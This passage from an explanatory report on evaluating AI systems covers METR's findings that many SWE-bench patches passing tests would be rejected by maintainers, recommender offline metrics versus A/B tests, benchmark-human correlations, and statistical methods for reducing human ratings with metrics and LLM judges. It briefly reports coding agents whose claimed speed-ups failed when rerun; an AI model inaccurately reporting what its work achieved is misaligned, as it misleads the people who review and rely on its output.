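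Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. If maintainers would accept half of all passing patches, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16, so the true acceptance rate could still be fairly high. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. These estimates are rough because METR's staff made them by comparing each patch with the human solution.

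In the larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches were written by people, and asked them to ignore missing tests.

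The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' scores from the tests were 34.9 percentage points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 above the adjusted one. Those two gaps imply the averages in the first row:

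| Patches | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human developers | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The AI figures are shares of all tasks, and patches that failed the tests count as rejected. Based on these averages, maintainers would reject about 60% of the AI patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR's summary describes the adjusted share as roughly half.

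The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, though it ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR is less confident that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5, and the difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best when released.

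METR's estimates of each model's "time horizon" give some reason to doubt that scores that are too high for every model still rank the models correctly. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
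| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when judged by the tests but joint last when judged by the maintainers, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The exact order is unreliable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and some of these figures are extrapolations. The only finding METR considers well established is that the tests overstate the models' performance overall.

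One objection is that the maintainers were enforcing personal taste. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul says good and bad style come down to the maintainer's opinion. The 68% baseline partly supports him. But the same maintainers judged the human patches, and some of the rejected AI patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Contributors also have to satisfy a project's maintainer, however subjective that person's standards are.

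A stronger reply, which METR makes itself, is that the agents had only one attempt. Human developers usually revise a patch after a review, and an agent could do the same. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. If so, a test score overstates what an agent achieves alone, but perhaps not what it achieves with a reviewer. The score would still leave out the reviewer's time, and neither METR study measured how many rounds of feedback the patches would have needed. METR suggests comparing the total time that agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

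The review conditions were also somewhat artificial, because the problems were old, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised patches that their project had already merged. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures don't describe the agents of late 2026.

### Better tests, and their limits

One remedy for tests that miss faults is to add more. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, which used the human solutions to generate extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed (about 20%).

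Some of those patches may have been correct. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test required behaviour specific to the human solution. For example, if the report about the calendar program requires only that it reject impossible dates, a test that also requires the exact wording of the human developer's error message would fail a correct patch. The team revised or removed those tests, but the 20% still depends on the remaining ones being fair.

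The original tests can have the same fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. METR examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem, but it had not chosen the patches at random. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

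*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during review into a separate set of tests. A patch might fix the reported problem but stop the program from working with older versions of another package. Reporting one result for function and another for the reviewers' requirements shows which kind of failure is common. The tests cover only requirements that a program can check, so they would miss a complaint that the code is hard to follow.

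Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster or less wasteful. Only one in nine included a test of the property it was meant to improve. Most tests in the merged patches also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patch had helped. The study found no association between including a test and being merged. In a pilot, researchers reran a set of rejected patches. The agent's claim held up in a quarter of them and failed in more than half, though mostly on workloads that another agent had constructed. A merge therefore shows that a maintainer accepted a patch, but someone still has to run the software to find out whether it is faster.

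### Recommendations and live tests

Companies that recommend products, films or articles can measure results directly. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new system and the rest to the old one, then compares clicks or sales. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the system. These tests take days or weeks and can lose money, so developers first compute offline scores from records of past behaviour. A common one is Recall@20, the share of the items a user later chose that appear in the system's first 20 suggestions.

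Past behaviour is a biased guide to what people prefer, because they can click only on what they see, and an earlier system decided what they saw. Suppose a shop showed a bestseller to 900 visitors and a lesser-known book to 100. The bestseller got 180 clicks and the other book got 30. A system that always recommends the bestseller would match six times as many recorded clicks as one that always recommends the other book, although only 20% of the people who saw the bestseller clicked on it, compared with 30% for the other book.

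If the old system chose at random with known probabilities, a developer can correct for this by dividing each click by the probability of showing that item. The bestseller then gets 180/0.9 = 200 clicks per 1,000 visitors, and the other book gets 30/0.1 = 300. The correction becomes unstable when an item was rarely shown. If only 10 visitors had seen the second book, each click would count as 100, so one accidental click would change the estimate by a third. No correction is possible for an item that nobody saw.

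*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) reports one of the largest checks of such estimates. The researchers had records of 39 live A/B tests on a commercial system, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations and included the probability of each choice. For each test, they used only the old system's records to estimate the gain in clicks, then compared the estimate with the gain in the live test. They used each test only once because two estimates compared with the same live result would not be independent.

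Simpler offline scores have a mixed record:

| Setting | Agreement between offline scores and live results |
|---|---|
| Swiss news site swissinfo.ch | A system that recommended random articles did significantly better live than offline, and a later study of five offline metrics found no general formula for live performance |
| Docear, which recommends research papers | Researchers concluded that offline evaluation was probably unsuitable |
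| Pinterest | Offline scores predicted some actions very well but not the most important one |
| OTTO, an online shop | One offline metric significantly predicted sales per click |

The first two cases come from the summary of earlier work in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (2023). The random system probably did better live because it encouraged readers to explore, whereas in the records it could get credit only for articles that readers had already found. According to the summary, none of these earlier comparisons accounted for the advantage of popular items or for changes over time.

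*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes in detail how the company checked its own offline metric. Pinterest's engineers rescored the images that users had seen in past sessions and measured how well the new scores matched what the users did, using the area under the precision-recall curve. They then compared the metric's predictions for several earlier changes to the system with the A/B test results. The metric was "extremely predictive" of whether people opened an image or clicked through to its source, but the engineers had difficulty predicting whether people saved it. Because Pinterest judged new rankings mainly by saves, the engineers kept the metric as a sanity check and a rough estimate.

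In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025), researchers at OTTO built a series of models that traded one offline metric against another and tested them on real customers. Their new metric, OD@20, predicted the share of clicks that led to a purchase, and the product of OD@20 and Recall@20 strongly predicted units sold. This makes sense if recall stands for the number of clicks, because sales equal clicks multiplied by purchases per click. One metric may therefore be too few, since a developer who looked only at recall could increase clicks on items that nobody buys.

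Simulations allow cleaner comparisons because researchers control how the users behave. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested 11 recommenders in six simulated environments. Offline scores correlated with performance, but improving the scores brought diminishing returns for the simulated users. The ranking of the recommenders also changed with the amount of data they started from, so an offline comparison at a large company may not hold for a new company with little data. How far these results apply to real people depends on how realistic the simulated users were.

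### Benchmarks and conversations

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard benchmarks predict which chat models people like talking to. They compared 160 benchmark scores with people's ratings of conversations with four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations, at least three people compared a Llama model with GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. A total of 2,104 people took part, and the researchers sorted the results into 55 categories, such as factual questions and writing.

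Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. There was no correlation for requests for help with language or for open questions, and the correlation was negative for three categories concerned with safety, dishonesty and harm. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may misbehave more easily under hostile questioning, or that the safety tests may not be very good.

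Each of these correlations is based on only four points, so even unrelated measures will often appear to agree. If two sets of four normally distributed scores are independent, their Pearson correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it will exceed 0.8 one time in ten. The study has 8,800 correlations (160 × 55), so about 880 would be that high even if every benchmark were unrelated to the measures it was compared with.

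Model size might explain why most of the correlations were high, though chance does not. The four models had nearly the same design and training and differed mainly in their number of parameters. If bigger models give better answers and also score higher on benchmarks, almost every benchmark will correlate with almost every rating, including benchmarks of skills that users don't need. The number of parameters would predict the ratings too. The study therefore can't show whether a benchmark would identify the better of two models of equal size from different companies.

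The small number of models also limits two other analyses by Schaeffer and colleagues. Each benchmark gives four scores, one per model, which can vary around their average in only three independent ways. Any set of benchmarks would therefore have given at most three underlying dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three account for the whole table of correlations, and interpret them as general ability, safety and more specialised skills. They also predicted each model's ratings closely with a formula fitted to the other three, but warn against reading much into this because the formula could use about 150 benchmark scores and was fitted to only three models.

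Their raters were also paid to compare conversations and did not depend on the answers. Reiter describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that came closer to real use. Andrew Bean and others measured how well language models responded to descriptions of health problems. The models did well when given the description directly or when another language model played the patient. When people had to describe the problem themselves, the results were much worse, because people often explained it confusingly. The participants still worked from invented scenarios, and Reiter would prefer a study of real patients with their own complaints.

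This result suggests that even when developers add simulated users to make a benchmark more realistic, its scores may be a poor measure of how well a model responds to a worried person who leaves out the main symptom.

### Which systems get a field test

Comparing a metric's scores with results in use can show that the metric predicted an outcome for certain systems, users and tasks. Choosing those systems by their scores on the same metric distorts the comparison. *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that companies use offline scores to pick the few candidates that go on to a live test. The primer also reports that the correlation between offline and live results is often weak or absent.

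Selection alone can produce that pattern. Suppose offline scores and live results have a correlation of 0.7 across all the candidates a company builds, and both follow a normal distribution. If the company tests only the top tenth by offline score, the correlation among those tested drops to about 0.37. With only eight live tests, this would be far from statistically significant, so the company would probably conclude that offline scores don't predict live results. Yet the score was useful, because the selected candidates' live results average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for all candidates.

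Testing some low-scoring candidates as well would give a fairer estimate, but the company would have to show real customers a system it expects to be worse. Academic researchers working with a small shop chose candidates to study how well offline scores predict live results. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018), they scored 800 recommenders on a range of offline metrics before selecting some for live tests. For 547 of the 800, no other recommender was at least as good on every metric and better on one. The researchers could therefore use the offline scores to rule out only about a third of the candidates unless they first decided which metrics mattered most.

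The code studies have a different selection problem. METR's 2025 tasks all came with many good tests, and such tasks may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work. The projects were also large and mature, with high standards for documentation and style. A start-up writing a prototype might use patches that those projects' maintainers would reject, so the test score could be a better guide there.

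Companies hold most of the evidence that would settle these questions, and outsiders can rarely check what they publish. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023), Hidasi and Czapp, who work for a recommendation company, expect researchers to keep relying on offline scores for this reason. Reiter suspected in 2018 that commercial translation providers had already run many A/B tests. He did not expect universities to run their own, so he asked the companies to publish just the correlations between their results and BLEU. Other researchers could then see where BLEU can substitute for a live test, and the companies would not have to reveal their systems or customers.

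## When a metric can replace or reduce human ratings

Developers who can't run a live test must decide how many human ratings to pay for. They can use a metric alone, human ratings alone, or a few human ratings combined with many automatic scores. A metric can score thousands of outputs at almost no cost, so chance has little effect on its average, but that average may rank the wrong system higher. Human ratings are the gold standard, so the average of enough of them is right, but the average of a small sample can be wrong by chance.

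### Bias and noise

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better people find translation system A than system B. The true difference, δ, is the gap between the systems' average human scores over an unlimited supply of passages. The developer can estimate it from human ratings of L passages or from metric scores on M passages. These are the expected squared errors:

human ratings alone: σ²/L

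metric alone: b² + s²/M

Here σ is the standard deviation, across passages, of the difference between the two systems' human scores, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between their metric scores after conversion to the human scale. The metric's bias, b, is the gap that would remain between its average difference and δ even if it scored every possible passage. Adding passages shrinks s²/M but not b², so when M is very large, the metric alone has the smaller error only if L is below σ²/b².

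With a σ of 25 points and a bias of 1.5 points, that limit is about 278 passages. The metric would be more accurate than the average human rating of 100 passages, which has a standard error of 2.5 points, but less accurate than the average for 400, which has a standard error of 1.25.

A developer who only wants to pick the better system also needs to know the direction of the bias. Suppose A is really better by 1 point. If the bias is +1.5, the metric puts A ahead by 2.5 points, and the developer chooses correctly. If the bias is −1.5, the metric puts B ahead by 0.5, and scoring a million more passages only makes the developer more confident in the wrong system. With human ratings, the developer would choose the wrong system about 34% of the time using 100 passages and about 21% using 400.

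Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how often metrics pick the worse of two systems. They used 1,324 pairs of into-English translation systems from WMT 2016 to 2019, with roughly 1,300 to 5,600 human ratings per system. By resampling the data, they separated errors caused by a metric's bias from those caused by chance in the test passages or the human ratings.

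| Metric | Wrong choices observed | Wrong choices from bias alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| chrF | 12.4% | 10.5% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| TER (translation error rate) | 18.4% | 17.3% |

The last column gives the estimated error rate with unlimited passages and noise-free human scores. This rate is only 1 or 2 points below the observed rate, so larger test sets would hardly help. A new set of human ratings as large as WMT's would lead to the wrong choice 4.7% of the time. Metrics did far worse on the SummEval summaries, where ROUGE-4's bias alone led to the wrong choice for 29% of pairs.

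BERTScore was about as accurate as 600 human ratings per system. A developer who could collect only 300 ratings per system would have gotten more accurate results, on average, from BERTScore. Even a perfectly consistent rater would have needed 300 ratings to match BERTScore, because some passages happen to suit one system better than the other.

Detecting small differences between systems takes many human ratings. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a 1-point difference on WMT's 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 ratings, even if the raters are perfectly consistent. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a 3-point difference would take about 1,100. The five best Chinese–English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of one another.

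The difference in BERTScore was statistically significant for more than half of the system pairs where the difference in human ratings was not. This is an advantage only if the metric's bias is smaller than the difference between the systems. A significance test on metric scores can't show whether the bias is that small.

The comparison also assumes that the human ratings are unbiased. The ratings came from crowd workers and researchers, and Wei and Jia note that professional linguists notice faults that crowd workers miss. They also cite a later study in which metrics agreed with linguists better than crowd workers did. If linguists' judgments are the standard, crowd ratings are biased too, and even a very large number of them might not beat a good metric.

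The figure of 600 ratings is an average over older systems, and a developer doesn't know the metric's bias for a new system. Soft pairwise accuracy doesn't measure that bias either, because it averages over many pairs of systems. The developer has to collect some human ratings to estimate the bias, and can then use those ratings to correct the metric.

### Correcting a metric with a few ratings

Prediction-powered evaluation makes this correction. To compare systems A and B, a developer would:

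1. Have both systems translate the same large set of passages, and score all the translations with the metric.
2. Choose L of the passages at random and have people rate both translations of each. The other U passages remain unrated.
3. On the rated passages, calculate the average human difference between the systems (H) and the average metric difference (F₁).
4. Calculate the average metric difference on the unrated passages (F₂).
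5. Add the metric's average error on the rated passages, H − F₁, to F₂.

The result is F₂ + (H − F₁). A more general version gives the metric a weight, λ:

estimate = H + λ × (F₂ − F₁)

The formula starts from the human average and adjusts it for luck in the choice of passages. If the metric gives A a larger lead on the rated passages than on the rest, the human average probably overstates A's lead, so the adjustment lowers it. Because the passages were chosen at random, F₁ and F₂ have the same expected value. For any fixed weight, the adjustment is therefore zero on average, and the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased. This guarantee fails if the developer sends raters only short or interesting passages.

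The weight affects only the variance of the estimate. With c as the covariance between the human and metric differences, and s² now the variance of the metric difference on the metric's own scale:

variance = [σ² − 2λc + λ²s²(1 + L/U)] / L

The variance is lowest when its derivative with respect to λ is zero, which gives the best weight:

λ = c / [s²(1 + L/U)]

Putting this weight back into the formula, and writing r for the correlation between the human and metric differences (c divided by σs), gives:

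variance = (σ²/L) × [1 − r² × U/(L + U)]

The average of human ratings alone has a variance of σ²/L, so the metric removes a share r² × U/(L + U) of that variance. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, the metric also reduces the number of ratings needed for the same precision by this share. The share is close to r² when unrated passages greatly outnumber rated ones.

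A metric that has a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings reduces the number of ratings needed by 0.6², or 36%, so 640 rated passages give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without the metric. With a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is only 9%. The reduction also depends on the number of unrated passages. If there are only as many unrated passages as rated ones, a correlation of 0.6 gives a reduction of 18%.

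Suppose raters have scored 200 of 2,000 passages and put A ahead by 3.0 points. On the metric, which runs from 0 to 1, A leads by 0.040 on those passages and by 0.030 on the other 1,800. The differences between systems on each passage have a standard deviation of 25 points in the human ratings and 0.15 on the metric, and their correlation is 0.6. The weight that minimizes the standard error is then 90, and the estimate is 3.0 + 90 × (0.030 − 0.040), or 2.1 points. Its standard error is 1.45 points, compared with 1.77 for the ratings alone. Matching that precision without the metric would take about 296 rated passages.

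### What metrics saved in practice

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 translation systems and at least 1,098 passages with human ratings. They treated the average over all the ratings as the truth. They then repeatedly drew 20 to 200 passages as the rated sample and 800 more whose ratings they hid, and checked the resulting estimates against that average.

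When used alone, the LLM judge GEMBA gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. With the correction, close to 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

The table gives the share of human ratings that each metric would save, averaged over all pairs of systems:

| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | chrF | BLEU |
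|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | COMETKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Even the best metrics would reduce 1,000 ratings only to between 814 and 907, compared with 640 in the example. A developer who had to pick a metric in advance might save fewer ratings, since the table shows the best of 25 to 35 metrics on each dataset. None of the data come from 2025, when several learned metrics did much worse at WMT.

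The savings are small because the metrics track human scores of single translations better than they track the difference in scores between two translations of the same passage. For Czech–Ukrainian, the average correlation was 0.43 with single scores and 0.25 with differences. The sentinel metrics showed that part of a metric's correlation with single scores can come from detecting hard passages.

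The best metric to use alone may not be the best one to correct with human ratings. On the English–Chinese data, GEMBA-MQM had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.919 and BERTScore 0.744, but BERTScore would save more ratings (11.3% against 9.0%). The correction removes a constant bias, so the savings depend on how closely the metric's differences follow the human ones from passage to passage. A metric whose differences consistently run opposite to the human ones can also help, because the best weight for it is negative.

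The choice of passages can reduce the number of ratings needed by more than the choice of metric can. On the three 2022 datasets, having people rate different passages for each system, rather than the same ones for both, would have raised the variance by 128% to 181%, so a developer would have needed more than twice as many ratings. On the later datasets, the variance would have risen by 16% to 56%.

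With few ratings, the method can also give false confidence, because the developer estimates the weight from the same small sample. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with only 20 rated passages. A standard test that should have found a false difference 5% of the time found one up to 12.3% of the time. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which uses random swaps like those in soft pairwise accuracy. This test assumes the differences are symmetric around their mean.

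### Noise in the ratings

Inconsistent raters limit how much a metric can reduce the number of human ratings needed, even when the metric is perfect. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used a similar correction to estimate a single system's average human score. They collected 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, and found that the metrics of the time, including ROUGE and METEOR, reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7% to 13%.

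The answers showed that a correction was needed. Among 1,455 distinct answers, raters judged about 76% correct, but only 21% had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. Most of the correct answers used different words from the reference.

Their formula separates the quality of the metric from the quality of the ratings. With many unrated outputs, it implies:

share of ratings saved = ρ² / (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average score that unlimited raters would give each output. The noise ratio, γ, is the variance caused by raters' inconsistency divided by the variance in true quality between outputs. A single rating has a reliability of 1/(1 + γ), so the saving is ρ² times that reliability.

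The example that reduced 1,000 ratings to 640 used a correlation of 0.6 with the raters' actual scores, which include noise. If 0.6 were the correlation with noise-free scores and γ were 1, the developer would need 820 ratings, a reduction of 18%.

A perfect metric has a ρ of 1, which gives these limits:

| What the raters judged | Noise ratio (γ) | Most a perfect metric could save |
|---|---|---|
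| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 45% |
| Overall quality of a summary | 1.00 | 50% |
| Correctness of an answer | 0.95 | 51% |
| Redundancy in a summary | 0.61 | 62% |
| Edits needed to fix a summary | 0.36 | 74% |

The limit exists because even a metric that ranks every summary correctly doesn't show what average score people would give. The developer still needs human ratings to estimate that average, and the noise in those ratings remains in the estimate.

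Chaganty and colleagues also simulated a perfect metric and report gains that correspond to savings of 58% to 86%. The 86% figure exceeds every limit in the table, probably because they used the average of two or three actual ratings as the perfect metric. That average contains some of the same noise as the ratings it was supposed to predict, so the limits from the formula are safer.

They prove that no other unbiased method using the same scores and ratings can guarantee a lower variance, given the same noise and correlation. The proof assumes that raters' errors on different outputs are unrelated, so a method that learned which raters were harsh might do better. Otherwise, larger savings require a better metric or more consistent ratings.

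Collecting more consistent ratings can raise the total cost of an evaluation. Asking people to edit a summary instead of grading its overall quality cut the noise ratio from 1.00 to 0.36, but raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. If precision is measured relative to the spread in true quality, the number of ratings needed is proportional to 1 − ρ² + γ, where ρ is the metric's correlation with true quality and γ is the noise ratio. At those prices, editing would be cheaper only if ρ² exceeded about 0.98. Editing also measures something slightly different from overall quality.

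### Judges no better than the model they grade

Another limit is that an LLM judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*).

A simple case shows where the limit of one half comes from. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and human labels are free of error.
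- The judge answers the question itself and approves the model's answer if the two match.
- The judge approves correct answers more often than incorrect ones.
- The developer has many unlabelled questions and wants to estimate the model's accuracy.

When the judge and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the judge is no more accurate than the model overall, the model is right in at least half of the disagreements, so at least half of the answers the judge rejects are correct.

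For two yes-or-no measures, the squared correlation is the product of two differences. The first is the judge's approval rate for correct answers minus its approval rate for incorrect ones, which can't exceed 1. The second is the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. At least half of the rejected answers are correct, so this difference can't exceed 0.5. The squared correlation, and with it the saving, is therefore at most one half.

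The saving is often smaller because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge and the model each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly:

| Questions that both get wrong | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 44% |
| 5 | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 20% |

A judge that answered 98 of 100 questions correctly, including all ten that the model got wrong, would reduce the number of human ratings needed by 81%. A developer can't count on finding such a judge for the newest and strongest models, which are the ones that most need evaluating.

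This derivation doesn't cover every judge. A judge that has a reference answer, or that can check a solution more easily than find one, may grade answers better than it produces them. A judge that reports its confidence also provides more information than one that gives only a verdict.

A different approach is to estimate a judge's error rates and allow for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates at which a judge approves correct and incorrect outputs into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is an old formula from medical screening:

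share correct = (share approved − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the judge's approval rate for correct answers and a₀ is its approval rate for incorrect ones. If a judge approves 90% of correct answers, 20% of incorrect ones and 70% of all answers, about 71% of the answers are correct.

The formula can fail when the error rates come from other systems. In the question-answering data of Chaganty and colleagues, 26% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L. If a new system used more of the reference's wording and 30% of its answers scored above 0.5, the formula would put its accuracy at about 120%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* extends the formula to error rates that vary between groups of outputs, but someone still has to determine those rates for a new system.

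### Checking a metric before relying on it

The procedure below applies to any metric. The example is an invented LLM judge called PlainScore, which grades how accurately a system rewrites hospital discharge letters in plain language, on a scale from 0 to 100.

1. Name the claim and the use. The hospital wants to choose between versions of its system, so the claim is that nurses would find the version with the higher average PlainScore more accurate. Approving single letters would be a different use and need different evidence. Following Bean and colleagues' advice to state what a definition excludes, the hospital notes that PlainScore does not cover ease of reading.

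2. Sample current systems. The hospital takes six versions that it might actually use and 200 recent letters chosen at random. Every version rewrites the same letters, which makes 1,200 outputs.

3. Collect repeated ratings. One nurse rates all 1,200 outputs, and another independently rates the 300 outputs for 50 of the letters. For estimating an average, rating a new letter is worth more than rating an old one twice, because a second rating reduces only the rater noise. But without some repeated ratings, the hospital can't tell how noisy they are.

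4. Choose the level. The hospital is choosing between versions, so it checks whether PlainScore puts their averages in the right order. To predict how many ratings PlainScore could save, it also takes the score difference between two versions on each letter and correlates PlainScore's differences with the nurses'.

5. Compare the metric with agreement between people. The two nurses' differences correlate at 0.50, and PlainScore's correlate with a nurse's at 0.45. PlainScore seems almost as good as a nurse, but a perfect metric would reach √0.50, or 0.71. The expected saving is 0.45², or about 20%, and a perfect metric would save 50%.

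6. Test close pairs. PlainScore orders 13 of the 15 pairs of versions as the nurses do. It gets all ten pairs right when its own scores are more than 5 points apart, but only three of the five closer pairs, which is little better than guessing. The ten successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the same six versions appear in all the pairs.

7. Insert known errors. The hospital changes a dose in 50 accurate outputs and rewords 50 others without changing their meaning. PlainScore drops noticeably for only 35 of the wrong doses, so the hospital adds a separate check that compares the numbers in each output with those in the original letter.

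8. Recheck after the models change. When a supplier updates the rewriting system or the judge, nurses rate the old and new versions on 50 fresh letters. Suppose PlainScore used to overstate a new version's lead by 1 point on average and now overstates it by 7. If the error varies between letters with a standard deviation of 14 points, the new average has a standard error of 2. A change of 6 points is then unlikely to be chance, and the hospital should repeat the whole check. It should do the same if developers start tuning the system to raise its PlainScore.

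Based on these results, the hospital could use PlainScore alone to discard versions that trail by more than 5 points. It would still need nurses' ratings to make the final choice between close versions. If nurses would normally have to rate 400 letters for that choice, scoring several thousand more letters with PlainScore would reduce the number they have to rate to about 320.
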